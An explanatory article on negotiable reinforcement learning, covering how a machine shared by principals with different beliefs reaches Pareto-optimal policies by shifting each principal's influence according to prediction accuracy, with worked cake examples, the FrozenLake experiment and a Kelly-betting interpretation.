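# Negotiable reinforcement learning and bargaining between parties who disagree in their predictions

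## The problem of a machine shared by parties who predict differently

Negotiable reinforcement learning is a theory of how one machine should act for several parties who want different things and expect different things to happen. The parties, usually called principals, might be two states that deploy a powerful AI system together, a few companies that share a security service, or a couple with one household robot. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) set out the framework under that name. Its central result is that under any agreement that can't be improved for one principal without making another worse off, the machine has to give more and more priority to whichever principal better predicted what it observes.

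Theories of shared decisions have mostly dealt with differences in what principals want. Differences in what they predict also matter, because principals sign an agreement before anyone knows how things will turn out, and each judges it by their own expectations. Two people who expect different futures can therefore both think they got the better deal from the same contract.

### Utilities, beliefs and policies

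A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the principal likes better. The sizes of the numbers matter as well as their order. Someone who values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30 would rather have half for certain than toss a coin for the whole, because the coin toss is worth only 15 on average. This average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is the expected utility. The probabilities are subjective, meaning they are based on how likely the principal thinks each outcome is.

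Bayesian updating is the standard way to revise such probabilities when evidence comes in. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. If you think a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, and it lands heads, your beliefs move from 50–50 to one third for fair and two thirds for two-headed, because heads had probability one half under the first hypothesis and one under the second. The same arithmetic applies to the shared machine, with principals in place of hypotheses.

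A policy is a complete plan that specifies, for every possible history of observations and actions, what the machine does next or the probability with which it chooses each action. The machine usually has only partial information about its surroundings, such as a camera image of a room. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state that the machine cannot see directly. The machine receives an observation whose probability depends on that state, then acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. This repeats for a set number of steps.

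In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) write one such model for each principal. The models have the same possible actions, possible observations and number of steps, so a single policy can run in all of them. Everything else may differ, including how actions change the world, how likely a given state is to produce a given observation, and the utility function. A principal's beliefs and utility function make up their outlook.

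Talking would not necessarily bring the principals to agreement. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed that they would have to agree if they started from the same prior beliefs and had common knowledge of their current ones, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Andrew Critch called both conditions very far from real life, since people come to a discussion with different genes, cultures and educations, and often misunderstand what they are disagreeing about. Critch and Russell's model drops the shared prior beliefs but keeps a demanding form of common knowledge, in which the principals know one another's beliefs, have already taken them into account, and have no wish to revise their own further. The model would not apply to Alice if she still suspected that Bob had seen something she hadn't, because she would do better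 to ask him about it than to bet against it.

### What counts as a good agreement

The theory requires the policy to be ex ante Pareto optimal. Let $\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi]$ be the utility that principal $j$ expects from policy $\pi$, calculated with $j$'s own probabilities. Then $\pi$ is ex ante Pareto optimal if every policy that would raise this expected utility for one principal would lower it for another. "Ex ante" means that the principals compare policies before the machine has observed or done anything.

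This condition is a very weak standard of fairness. A policy that always gives Alice the whole cake meets it, because any change in Bob's favour would leave Alice with less. The condition excludes waste, which Critch cares about for a practical reason. Each principal has an outside option, which is what they expect to get without a deal. As Critch explained to Filan, a plan that leaves possible improvements unused may needlessly give one party less than their outside option. That party would then reject the plan, even though both sides could have liked an improved version.

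### Harsanyi's theorem and the fixed-weight rule

For parties who share their beliefs, the economist John Harsanyi had found the form of a good agreement long before. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) describes Harsanyi's 1955 paper as the seminal work on combining preferences under risk, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lays out the theorem as AI researchers now use it. Suppose that every person's choices obey the usual axioms of expected utility, and that the machine's do too. Suppose also that whenever everybody prefers one prospect to another, the machine ranks them the same way. Then the machine's utility function has to be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

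$$U = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n$$

The weights are constant, whatever the outcome. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because someone who did not know which person they would be should think each equally likely. But the theorem does not specify their values, and principals with unequal bargaining power could agree on unequal weights. The fixed-weight rule is to maximise the weighted sum using these constant weights. This rule is attractive to anyone drafting an agreement because they can settle the question of priority by picking one number per party.

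Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to accept the same odds for every prospect, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* puts it in a footnote, and Critch remarked to Filan that the theorem tacitly assumes everyone has access to the same facts. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the theorem fails when the preferences to be combined rest on subjective probabilities.

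Economists knew of this problem well before AI researchers took it up. *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules* (2024) cites Philippe Mongin's 1995 result that, when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, only a dictatorship can respect every unanimous preference (the Pareto condition) and also behave like a single rational person with one set of beliefs and one set of tastes. So a group that wants to keep the Pareto condition without a dictator can't require its machine to behave like such a person.

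### Two people and a cake

The papers on negotiable reinforcement learning illustrate the problem with an example. Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or give each of them half. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, and neither cares about the cake's colour.

Alice and Bob disagree about the colour the robot will see. Alice gives 90% to red and 10% to green, and Bob gives the reverse. The numbers are the same in both versions of the example, but in Critch and Russell's the disagreement is about the cake itself, and in the one by Desai and colleagues it is about how the robot's sensors will show the cake. Each knows the other's beliefs and utilities.

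They could also consider a policy that gives Alice everything if the robot sees red and Bob everything if it sees green. Alice expects $0.9 \times 30 + 0.1 \times 0 = 27$ from this. Bob, who is as sure of green as Alice is of red, also expects 27.

| Policy | Worth to Alice, by her beliefs | Worth to Bob, by his beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Always cut the cake in half | 20 | 20 |
| Always give Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |
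| Always give Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Red, all to Alice; green, all to Bob | 27 | 27 |

Both prefer the last policy to an equal split. It is a bet on the colour, with the cake as the stake.

A robot that follows the fixed-weight rule cannot carry out this policy. If Alice has weight $r$ and Bob has weight $1-r$, then once the robot has seen the colour, the three options score $30r$ for all to Alice, 20 for the split and $30(1-r)$ for all to Bob. The colour does not affect these scores because it does not affect how much anyone enjoys cake. So whatever the colour, the robot gives the cake to Bob if $r$ is below one third, gives it to Alice if $r$ is above two thirds, and cuts it in half if $r$ is in between.

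When $r$ is exactly one third or two thirds, two options tie, and the robot could choose between them by the cake's colour. Critch and Russell check every case and show that any policy of this kind still leaves at least one of Alice and Bob expecting less than 27. With $r$ at one third, for instance, the robot could split a red cake and give a green one to Bob, a policy that Bob would value at 29 but Alice at only 18.

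Alice and Bob each expect the extra 7 points only because they disagree. If both had given red a probability of 50%, the colour policy would have been worth 15 to each, and they would have cut the cake in half instead. Whichever colour turns up under the colour policy, one of them ends with 30 and the other with nothing.

To reach agreements like this one in general, the machine needs weights that change. Under the shifting-weight rule, a principal's influence, meaning their current share of priority, starts at an agreed weight and then rises or falls with the probability they gave to what the machine has observed.

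### Where the idea came from

Critch first published the result in a single-author paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Critch was then a research fellow, announced it in January 2017. Later that year, Critch and Stuart Russell, both at the University of California, Berkeley, followed with *Servant of Many Masters*. Their 2018 paper with Nishant Desai, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, added a small experiment in a simulated grid world.

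Critch and Russell imagine two nations, allies or adversaries, deciding whether to deploy a very powerful AI system together. If they cannot agree on what a joint system should do, each may race to build its own, and neither will have enough time to make its system safe. Critch's stated aim was to start a research programme that would make joint ownership more attractive than such a race. Critch and Russell also considered more ordinary uses, such as office software that serves a whole team.

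MIRI's January 2017 announcement, *New paper*, adds a reason why beliefs in particular need attention. MIRI thinks the rivals ought to cooperate anyway, because whose values a superintelligent system has matters far less than whether it is safely aligned with anyone's. But developers disagree widely about how hard alignment is, so they don't all see the race as equally dangerous. A formal way to settle policy disagreements might give them a reason to cooperate even if they don't agree about the danger.

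This is plausible, though none of the three papers tests it. They show that a better joint policy exists in theory, but not whether two governments that distrust each other would find it attractive enough to share a system. The obstacle may well be something other than the policy's terms. In the interview with Filan, Critch made fairly modest claims for the work, describing the paper as partly a way of drawing attention to a neglected area. The mathematics is simple, and Critch guessed that nobody had done it earlier because the people who study sequential decisions and the people who study disagreement had rarely interacted. Critch also has reservations about using the rule.

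The name "negotiable reinforcement learning" is a little misleading. In reinforcement learning, a machine usually learns what to do by trial and error from the rewards it receives. A conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* correctly objected, in a published review, that the paper describes planning under uncertainty instead, because the principals' models are known in advance and the machine calculates its actions from them. This matters to anyone applying the theory because the principals have to supply their probabilities and utilities before the machine can start.

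Another reviewer found the idea "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality. The reviewer thought people often choose a fairer deal over an efficient one that favours the other side.

Critch told Filan in 2020 that individual researchers had shown interest in the work but that there had been no flurry of follow-up. As of late 2026, no paper seems to extend the theorem directly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites the theorem for the point about common beliefs, then turns to other objections to combining preferences.

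Newer work has mostly studied either shared agents or differing predictions, rather than both together. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that helps several people with widely different preferences, and look for ways to learn those preferences without giving anyone a reason to misreport them. In *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (2026), several principals jointly offer payment to one agent whose actions they cannot see. Neither paper focuses on conflicting predictions. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), forecasters built on language models have different beliefs and wager on their own predictions, but they do not share a machine whose actions they need to agree on.

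## Computing the joint policy

The cake example has few enough policies to compare by hand. For larger problems, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives a general procedure, which the two later papers use with small changes. The procedure combines the principals' outlooks into one standard planning problem, then solves it backward from the last step. It works for any number of principals, but two are enough to illustrate it.

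### Writing the outlooks in a common form

Principal $j$ describes the machine's task as a POMDP with seven parts:

- $\mathcal{S}^j$ is the set of states that $j$ thinks the world could be in.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the machine.
- $T^j$ holds $j$'s probabilities for how the world changes. $\mathbb{P}^j(s_{i+1}\mid s_i,a_i)$ is the chance of state $s_{i+1}$ at the next step if the machine takes action $a_i$ in state $s_i$.
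- $U^j$ assigns a utility to each complete sequence of states, written $\bar s$.
- $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations the machine could receive.
- $\Omega^j$ holds $j$'s probabilities for those observations. $\mathbb{P}^j(o_i\mid s_i)$ is the chance of observing $o_i$ in state $s_i$.
- $n$ is the number of steps.

The superscript $j$ is a label, not a power. Principal $j$ also gives a probability $\mathbb{P}^j(s_1)$ to each possible initial state.

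Only the parts without a superscript have to match, so the states can differ completely. Alice's states might describe what the baker put in the cake and Bob's the lighting in the room, as long as both can say how likely the camera is to report red.

Most planning models add up a reward for each step, but here utility depends on the whole sequence of states. For example, a principal can therefore care about whether the house ever got cold as well as how warm it was on average.

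The machine stores its full history, which at step $i$ is $h_i=(o_{\le i},a_{<i})$, all observations up to and including step $i$ and all earlier actions. Principal $j$ computes the probability of a complete course of events under policy $\pi$ by multiplying $\mathbb{P}^j(s_1)$ by three factors for every step: the probability of the observation, the probability of the machine's action under the policy, and the probability of the next state. Both principals know the policy, so they agree on the probability of each action and can disagree only about the other probabilities.

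### Mixing policies and weighting expectations

Each policy corresponds to a point on a graph with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. In the cake example, a policy without randomness picks one of three divisions for a red cake and one of three for a green cake, so there are nine such policies. The table shows Alice's expected utility and then Bob's for each policy, with each person's calculated from their own beliefs.

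| | Green: all to Alice | Green: half each | Green: all to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red: all to Alice** | 30, 0 | 29, 18 | 27, 27 |
| **Red: half each** | 21, 2 | 20, 20 | 18, 29 |
| **Red: all to Bob** | 3, 3 | 2, 21 | 0, 30 |

The procedure also lets the machine choose between policies at random. It draws a random number before it starts, picks a policy accordingly and keeps to that policy until the end. Everyone has to agree on the odds of this draw. If the machine follows $\pi$ with probability $p$ and $\pi'$ otherwise, principal $j$ expects

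$$p\,\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi]+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi']$$

As $p$ goes from 0 to 1, the resulting points form a straight line between the two policies. The attainable points therefore form a convex set, which contains the whole line between any two of its points. For the cake, this set is a polygon whose upper right boundary runs through (30, 0), (29, 18), (27, 27), (18, 29) and (0, 30). The equal split, at (20, 20), lies well inside.

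Critch counts a policy as Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for both principals, and uses convexity to show that such policies are exactly the ones that maximise

$$\sum_{j=1}^{2}w^j\,\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi]$$

for some weights $w^1,w^2\ge 0$ that sum to one. One direction is easy. A policy that was better for both principals would have a higher weighted sum, so a policy that maximises the sum has no such rival.

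Conversely, every Pareto optimal policy has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. No attainable point lies both above and to the right of the policy's point. Because the attainable set is convex, you can draw a straight line through that point with the whole set on one side, and the slope of the line gives the weights. In the cake example, the colour policy at (27, 27) has the highest weighted sum as long as Alice's weight is between 2/11 and 9/11, which includes equal weights.

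Each principal's expectation in the sum uses that principal's own beliefs. The machine does not average Alice's 90% for red and Bob's 10% into a joint forecast of 50%, which would remove the reason for the bet.

The effect of the weights also depends on the scale of the utilities. Doubling every number in Alice's utility function has the same effect as doubling her weight relative to Bob's. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, warn of this in a related problem, where one policy has to suit several experts' models. An expert who uses large rewards can bias the policy towards their model, so the experts need a common scale. Principals likewise have to settle their scales before they can bargain over the starting weights.

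The papers do not all define Pareto optimality in the same way. Desai and colleagues use Critch's definition, which economists call weak Pareto optimality. Critch and Russell use the stricter condition that nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. When one of the weights is zero, a policy can meet the weak condition but fail the strict one. Suppose the robot could also wash Bob's car without affecting Alice. If Alice has all the weight, washing the car and leaving it dirty score the same, so the robot may do either. Leaving it dirty meets the weak condition, because nothing would make Alice better off. It fails the strict one, because Bob could have had a clean car without Alice losing anything.

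The result about weights is therefore correct as Critch states it, but Critch and Russell's version holds only if both weights are positive. Under the weak definition, a policy that serves player 1 "without regard for player 2", in Critch's words, always qualifies, even if it leaves Bob's car dirty. Anyone drafting an agreement can rule out that outcome by keeping every starting weight above zero.

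### Combining the models with a hidden coin

Comparing whole policies quickly becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. With three actions and two possible observations, there are nine deterministic policies for one step, 729 for two steps and nearly 4.8 million for three. Critch's procedure avoids this by combining the principals' two POMDPs into a third, to which standard planning methods apply.

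Suppose someone tosses a biased coin $B$ before the machine starts. It lands on 1 with probability $w^1$ and on 2 with probability $w^2$. If it lands on 1, the world works as Alice believes and her utility function counts, and if it lands on 2, the same is true for Bob. The machine never sees the coin, but its observations may give it evidence about how the coin landed.

Formally, a state of the combined model is a pair $(j,s)$, in which $j$ is the result of the toss and $s$ is a state from principal $j$'s model. The initial probabilities and the utilities are

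$$\mathbb{P}(j,s_1)=w^j\,\mathbb{P}^j(s_1),\qquad U(j,\bar s)=U^j(\bar s)$$

After that, $j$ never changes, and principal $j$'s own probabilities govern both how $s$ changes and what the machine observes. (The formal definitions in Critch and in Critch and Russell multiply the observation probabilities by an extra factor of $\mathbb{P}(B=j)$. This must be a slip, since the probabilities would then not sum to one, and anyone programming the model should leave the factor out.)

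A policy's expected utility in the combined model is the average of what it achieves under each result of the toss:

$$\mathbb{E}[U;\pi]=\sum_{j=1}^{2}\mathbb{P}(B=j)\,\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi]=\sum_{j=1}^{2}w^j\,\mathbb{E}^j[U^j;\pi]$$

This is the weighted sum that a Pareto optimal policy must maximise. So a policy is Pareto optimal for the two principals exactly when it is optimal for this single POMDP for some weights.

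Neither principal believes in the coin, since Alice and Bob each think their own model is right. Critch calls $B$ "merely a fiction", and notes that it mixes up facts with values, because one toss determines both how the world works and which goals the machine should pursue. Critch also speculates that people may do something similar. Someone who was in effect acting for a mixture of outlooks would come to favour one set of values as evidence came in, and might experience this as finding the answer to a moral question.

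### The recursion

The machine can solve the combined problem by working backwards. It first computes the best action at the last step for every history that could have led there. It then moves to the step before, where it can again pick the best action for each history because it has already computed what it would do next in each case. It continues this way to the first step. This is the usual way to solve planning problems, and it relies on Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, which is that whatever has happened so far, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal from there on.

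Applied to the combined model, the method gives the following condition for each step $i$ and history $h_i$:

$$\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_i)\in\operatorname*{argmax}_{\alpha\in\Delta\mathcal{A}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{2} w^j\;\mathbb{P}^j\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big)\;\mathbb{E}^j\big[U^j\mid h_i;\,a_i\sim\alpha;\,\pi_{>i}\big]$$

- $\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_i)$ is the set of probabilities with which the machine chooses among its actions at step $i$, given its history.
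- $\Delta\mathcal{A}$ contains every way of spreading probability over the actions, and $\alpha$ is one of these. "Argmax" means the choices of $\alpha$ that make the sum as large as possible.
- $w^j$ is principal $j$'s starting weight.
- $\mathbb{P}^j(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i}))$ is the probability that principal $j$'s original model gives to everything the machine has observed, supposing that the machine takes the actions it did take. The "do" means that the actions count as given and not as evidence about the world.
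- $\mathbb{E}^j[U^j\mid h_i;\,a_i\sim\alpha;\,\pi_{>i}]$ is the utility that principal $j$ would expect after updating their own beliefs on the history, if the machine now drew its action from $\alpha$ and then followed the rest of the policy.

To find the probability of the observations, you add up all the sequences of states that could have produced them:

$$\mathbb{P}^j\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big)=\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_i}\mathbb{P}^j(s_1)\prod_{k=1}^{i}\mathbb{P}^j(o_k\mid s_k)\prod_{k=1}^{i-1}\mathbb{P}^j(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)$$

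A policy that meets the condition at every history is Pareto optimal. Conversely, every Pareto optimal policy has some starting weights for which it meets the condition at every history it can reach.

The proof takes only a few lines. In the combined model, the best $\alpha$ after history $h_i$ is the one with the highest expected utility. That expectation is an average over the two ways the coin may have fallen:

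$$\mathbb{E}\big[U\mid h_i;\,a_i\sim\alpha;\,\pi_{>i}\big]=\sum_{j=1}^{2}\mathbb{P}(B=j\mid h_i)\;\mathbb{E}^j\big[U^j\mid h_i;\,a_i\sim\alpha;\,\pi_{>i}\big]$$

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the coin landed on $j$, in light of the history:

$$\mathbb{P}(B=j\mid h_i)=\frac{w^j\,\mathbb{P}^j\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big)}{w^1\,\mathbb{P}^1\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big)+w^2\,\mathbb{P}^2\big(o_{\le i}\mid \mathrm{do}(a_{<i})\big)}$$

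The machine's action probabilities do not appear here because they cancel. The machine chooses its actions without seeing the coin, so the same probabilities would multiply every term in the numerator and denominator. The denominator is the same for every $\alpha$, so multiplying the expectation by it gives the sum in the recursion without changing which $\alpha$ is best.

This fraction is principal $j$'s influence in the shifting-weight rule. The machine can therefore run on a record of each principal's current beliefs about the state of the world and each principal's influence, which it updates after every observation.

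Critch and Russell note that the condition does not constrain the machine at histories to which every principal gave probability zero. The sum is then zero whatever the machine does, so any action satisfies the condition. An agreement could fix this by specifying a default action, or by requiring each principal to give every possible observation at least a small probability.

### When the principals agree

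If the principals have the same beliefs, they give the same probability to every history. That probability is then a common factor in the sum and makes no difference to the choice of action. The two expectations also use the same beliefs, so they combine into one:

$$\pi_i(\cdot\mid h_i)\in\operatorname*{argmax}_{\alpha\in\Delta\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[w^1U^1+w^2U^2\mid h_i;\,a_i\sim\alpha;\,\pi_{>i}\big]$$

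This is Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that never change. The fixed-weight rule is thus a special case of the shifting-weight rule.

Influence can stay constant even if the principals disagree about other things, as long as they predict the same observations. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on what the camera will show but not on whether the cake contains nuts, which no picture would reveal. Neither gains influence, but the machine still uses Alice's beliefs about nuts to judge what a slice is worth to her, and Bob's to judge what it is worth to him. It therefore isn't maximising a single utility function under a single set of beliefs.

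### Dividing one cake, then two

Suppose that Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees red. Alice gave red a probability of 0.9 and Bob gave it 0.1, so their weights are now 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores $0.9\times30=27$, an even split scores $0.9\times20+0.1\times20=20$, and giving Bob the whole cake scores $0.1\times30=3$. The robot therefore gives the cake to Alice. If it sees green instead, the weights are reversed and Bob gets the cake, so the recursion produces the colour policy, which settles the bet between them.

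The score of 27 is the robot's weighted total after it has seen red. Alice also expected 27 before the robot looked, but that is a coincidence. Once the robot has seen red, she knows she is getting the whole cake, which she values at 30.

Adding a second cake shows why the robot needs to remember what it has seen. Suppose the second cake arrives after the robot has divided the first, and each person's utility is the sum of their utilities from the two cakes. Alice gives each cake a 90% chance of being red, whatever the colour of the other, and Bob's probabilities are again the reverse. The robot works backwards, starting with the second cake.

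| Colours of the two cakes | Alice's influence | Score: all to Alice | Score: half each | Score: all to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 0.99 | 29.6 | 20 | 0.4 |
| One of each | 0.50 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| Green, green | 0.01 | 0.4 | 20 | 29.6 |

If the cakes have different colours, Alice and Bob have predicted equally well overall, and the robot cuts the second cake in half. How it divides the first cake does not affect this, so it still gives that cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green.

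By her own beliefs, Alice expects 27 from the first cake and $0.81\times30+0.18\times20+0.01\times0=27.9$ from the second. Bob expects the same amounts by his. If the robot had treated each cake as a separate bet on that cake's colour, both would have expected 27 from each cake. The difference is small, but it means that a series of separate bets can leave both principals worse off than one policy for the whole series, even when each bet looks efficient.

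### Why no fixed-weight rule reaches 27 for both

Critch proves case by case that no fixed-weight rule can match the colour policy for a single cake, but there is a shorter argument. If Alice's fixed weight $r$ is at most one half, giving her the whole cake scores $30r$, at most 15, while an even split scores 20. The robot therefore never gives Alice the whole cake, however it breaks ties between its other options, and she cannot expect more than 20. If $r$ is at least one half, the same argument applies to Bob. So at least one of them expects 20 or less, well short of 27.

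The starting weights $w^1$ and $w^2$ are also constant, but they multiply what each principal expects from the whole policy before the robot has seen anything. Outcomes that follow a red cake already count for more in Alice's expectation than in Bob's, because she thinks red is likelier. The fixed-weight rule goes wrong by applying its weights only after the robot has seen the colour, when both expectations take that colour as given and no longer reflect how likely each principal thought it was. The probability terms in the recursion restore that information.

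### The cost of solving the combined problem

The coin adds little to the size of the problem, since the combined model has only as many states as the principals' models have in total. But POMDPs are already hard to solve. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1987 proof by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis that planning a fixed number of steps ahead in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. Roughly, this means that the planning needs only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take an enormous amount of time in the worst cases.

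Brice et al. and Bovy et al. study a problem similar to the principals', in which one policy must do well in several POMDPs at once, for instance because ecologists disagree about how to protect an endangered bird. Bovy et al. use the same device as Critch, a hidden variable that determines which model is true. But they maximise the reward in whichever model is worst for the policy. The best such policy also maximises a weighted sum for some weights, but those weights come from the worst case rather than from an agreement.

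The running times that Bovy and colleagues report give some idea of how long principals would need to compute a joint policy. In one set of tests, a robot had to find valuable rocks on a small grid. With two models, solving the joint problem took about twice as long as solving all the models separately. It took 18 times as long with three models and 65 times as long with four. Some of this time goes into finding the worst-case weights, a step principals could skip if they had already agreed on their weights.

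Brice and colleagues have a faster exact method, but the longest problem they solved had seven steps. That problem, with 32 states and two models, took about two and a half minutes. Another, with 574 states and 35 models, took 13 minutes for five steps. The number of steps affected the running time most. Seven steps is very few for a household robot, let alone a system shared by two governments, so any real joint machine would have to rely on approximations.

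For small problems, Brice and colleagues' method could still be useful in a negotiation. It builds a list of what the possible policies would achieve in each model, and drops a policy only when another does at least as well in all of them. With one model per principal, the remaining policies include a best one for every possible set of starting weights. The principals could compute this list once and bargain over it, without solving the problem again whenever someone proposed new weights.

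### The FrozenLake experiment

Desai and colleagues ran the only published test of the shifting-weight rule in a simulation. They adapted FrozenLake, a grid world from OpenAI's Gym collection of test environments, in which the machine moves north, south, east or west and earns a reward when it reaches a goal. Their version has two goals. Principal 1 wants the machine to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice is slippery, so that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the machine to the wrong neighbouring square.

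The policy was computed with point-based value iteration, which works out good plans for a sample of possible beliefs (here, 331 points) and uses those plans for the beliefs in between. The machine's belief in this case includes its probability for each result of the hidden coin, which is the same as each principal's influence.

The machine was first placed in a world without slips, as Principal 1 expected. It set off towards goal 2, in the top right corner. By frame 9 it had made eight successful moves in a row, and it turned downwards and went to goal 1. Principal 1 had given each successful move a probability of 1 and Principal 2 had given it 0.8, so each success multiplied the ratio of Principal 1's influence to Principal 2's by 1.25, and eight successes multiplied it by almost six. If the principals had started with equal weights, Principal 1 would have had about 86% of the influence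 by then. The paper does not report the starting weights, so readers can't work out Principal 1's actual share when the machine turned.

The same policy then ran in the slippery world, where the first move slipped. Principal 1 had given slips a probability of zero, so this slip reduced their influence to zero permanently, because every later calculation multiplies by that zero. The machine went to goal 2.

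Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect during each run, because someone who expects nothing more from a shared machine may be tempted to stop cooperating. For each position in both runs, they simulated 100 continuations in the losing principal's own model and averaged the rewards. In the world without slips, Principal 2 remained hopeful until frame 9, which was reasonable given their beliefs because a single slip would have given them all the influence. Their expectations then dropped sharply. In the slippery world, Principal 1's expectations collapsed after the first move.

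Principal 1's case is a little artificial. Their model had just failed completely, but the simulation restarted it from the machine's new square, as if they still believed that slips never happen. A real principal would probably have changed their mind about the ice. The principals also had no way to withdraw, so the experiment measured whether they had a reason to quit, not whether people would quit.

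One small grid is very little evidence about how the rule would work in practice. The machine always knew which square it was on, so the only thing hidden from it was the coin. One conference reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues wanted a test environment that was itself a POMDP, and another objected that the problem had very few states. The paper describes one run in each world, with a single pair of opposing beliefs. Those runs confirm that the program does what the theorem requires, which the proof already implied. The paper does not compare this machine with one that follows the fixed-weight rule, so the experiment does not measure how much the principals would gain by letting influence shift.

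## How each observation moves influence from one party to the other

In the FrozenLake simulation, every successful move shifted some influence from Principal 2 to Principal 1. These transfers followed automatically from the principals' initial forecasts. Critch interprets them as the machine settling bets between the principals, with influence as the stake.

### A bet on every observation

Critch and Russell introduce the idea with a trivia question. Alice and Bob disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base an important decision on the answer, but they might still bet 100 dollars on it. If they ask a friend to hold the money, the birth year matters to the friend because it determines whom to pay. The cake's colour matters to the robot for the same reason.

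Alice and Bob each start with an influence of 0.5. Whoever predicted the colour better moves to 0.9, and the other moves to 0.1. Alice thinks red is 90% likely, so she expects to end up with $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.82$ on average. Bob thinks green is 90% likely, so he also expects 0.82. Their expectations sum to 1.64, more than the total influence of 1, because each of them uses their own probabilities. Alice expects Bob to end up with 0.18 on average. Someone who thought both colours equally likely would expect each of them to stay at 0.5 on average.

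This works for any disagreement about what the machine will observe. Suppose a principal has influence $v$ and gives an event probability $p$. Let $m$ be the average of all the principals' forecasts, weighted by influence. The principal's influence becomes $vp/m$ if the event happens and $v(1-p)/(1-m)$ if it doesn't, so by their own beliefs they expect

$$p\cdot\frac{vp}{m}+(1-p)\cdot\frac{v(1-p)}{1-m}=v+v\,\frac{(p-m)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

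The last term is never negative, so no principal expects to lose influence, and every principal whose forecast differs from the average expects to gain some. Alice and Bob each expect to gain 0.32, but they would expect to gain only 0.005 if their forecasts for red had been 55% and 45%.

A party's possible gain and loss of influence can differ in size. In another of Critch's examples, Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If they start with equal influence, Alice's share rises to 0.82 if the Horsemen appear and falls to 0.11 if they don't. She can lose more than she can gain because the average forecast, at 55%, already favors the Horsemen appearing. Both still expect to hold about 0.75 of the influence afterwards.

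### Why the update matches Kelly betting

Gamblers have a formula for how much to stake on a favourable bet, which John Kelly published in 1956. A Kelly bettor chooses the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth. Suppose a ticket costs $m$ and pays 1 if the event happens. Someone who gives the event a higher probability $p$ should then spend this fraction of their wealth on tickets:

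$$f=\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

Suppose Alice has 0.5 to bet, gives red a probability of 0.9, and can buy tickets at a price of 0.5. The formula tells her to stake 80% of her money, which is 0.4. This buys her 0.8 tickets and leaves her with 0.1. If the cake is red, the tickets pay 0.8 and she ends up with 0.9. If it is green, she has only the remaining 0.1. The shifting-weight rule gives the same figures for her influence.

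Demski (2021), in *Superrational Agents Kelly Bet Influence!*, explains why the two always agree. A Kelly bettor would end up with the same amount by betting everything they have, with a share $p$ on the event and the remaining $1-p$ against it. Betting against yourself is a little silly, but it makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

| | Bet on red | Bet on green | Holds after red | Holds after green |
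|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bob | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

If the cake is red, the people who bet on red divide the whole pot in proportion to their bets. Alice placed 0.45 of the 0.5 bet on red, so she gets 90% of the pot. Her bet on red is her influence multiplied by the probability she gave to red, and dividing by the total bet on red makes the shares sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, with the principals as hypotheses. The price of a red ticket is the fraction of all the money that is bet on red, which equals the average forecast for red, weighted by influence. At that price, whoever runs the betting breaks even.

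A commenter on the post suggested that other betting strategies would work equally well, as long as everyone used the same one. For instance, many gamblers reduce their risk by staking only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, which is called fractional Kelly betting. If Alice and Bob both staked half the Kelly amount, the first ticket would still cost 0.5, but Alice would have 0.7 after a red cake instead of 0.9.

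Halving the stakes would distort the shares further after a second cake. If one cake is red and the other green, full Kelly betting returns both Alice and Bob to 0.5. With half the stakes, Alice ends at about 0.45 if the red cake comes first and about 0.55 if the green one does. Influence would then depend on the order of the observations, which has no bearing on who predicted them better.

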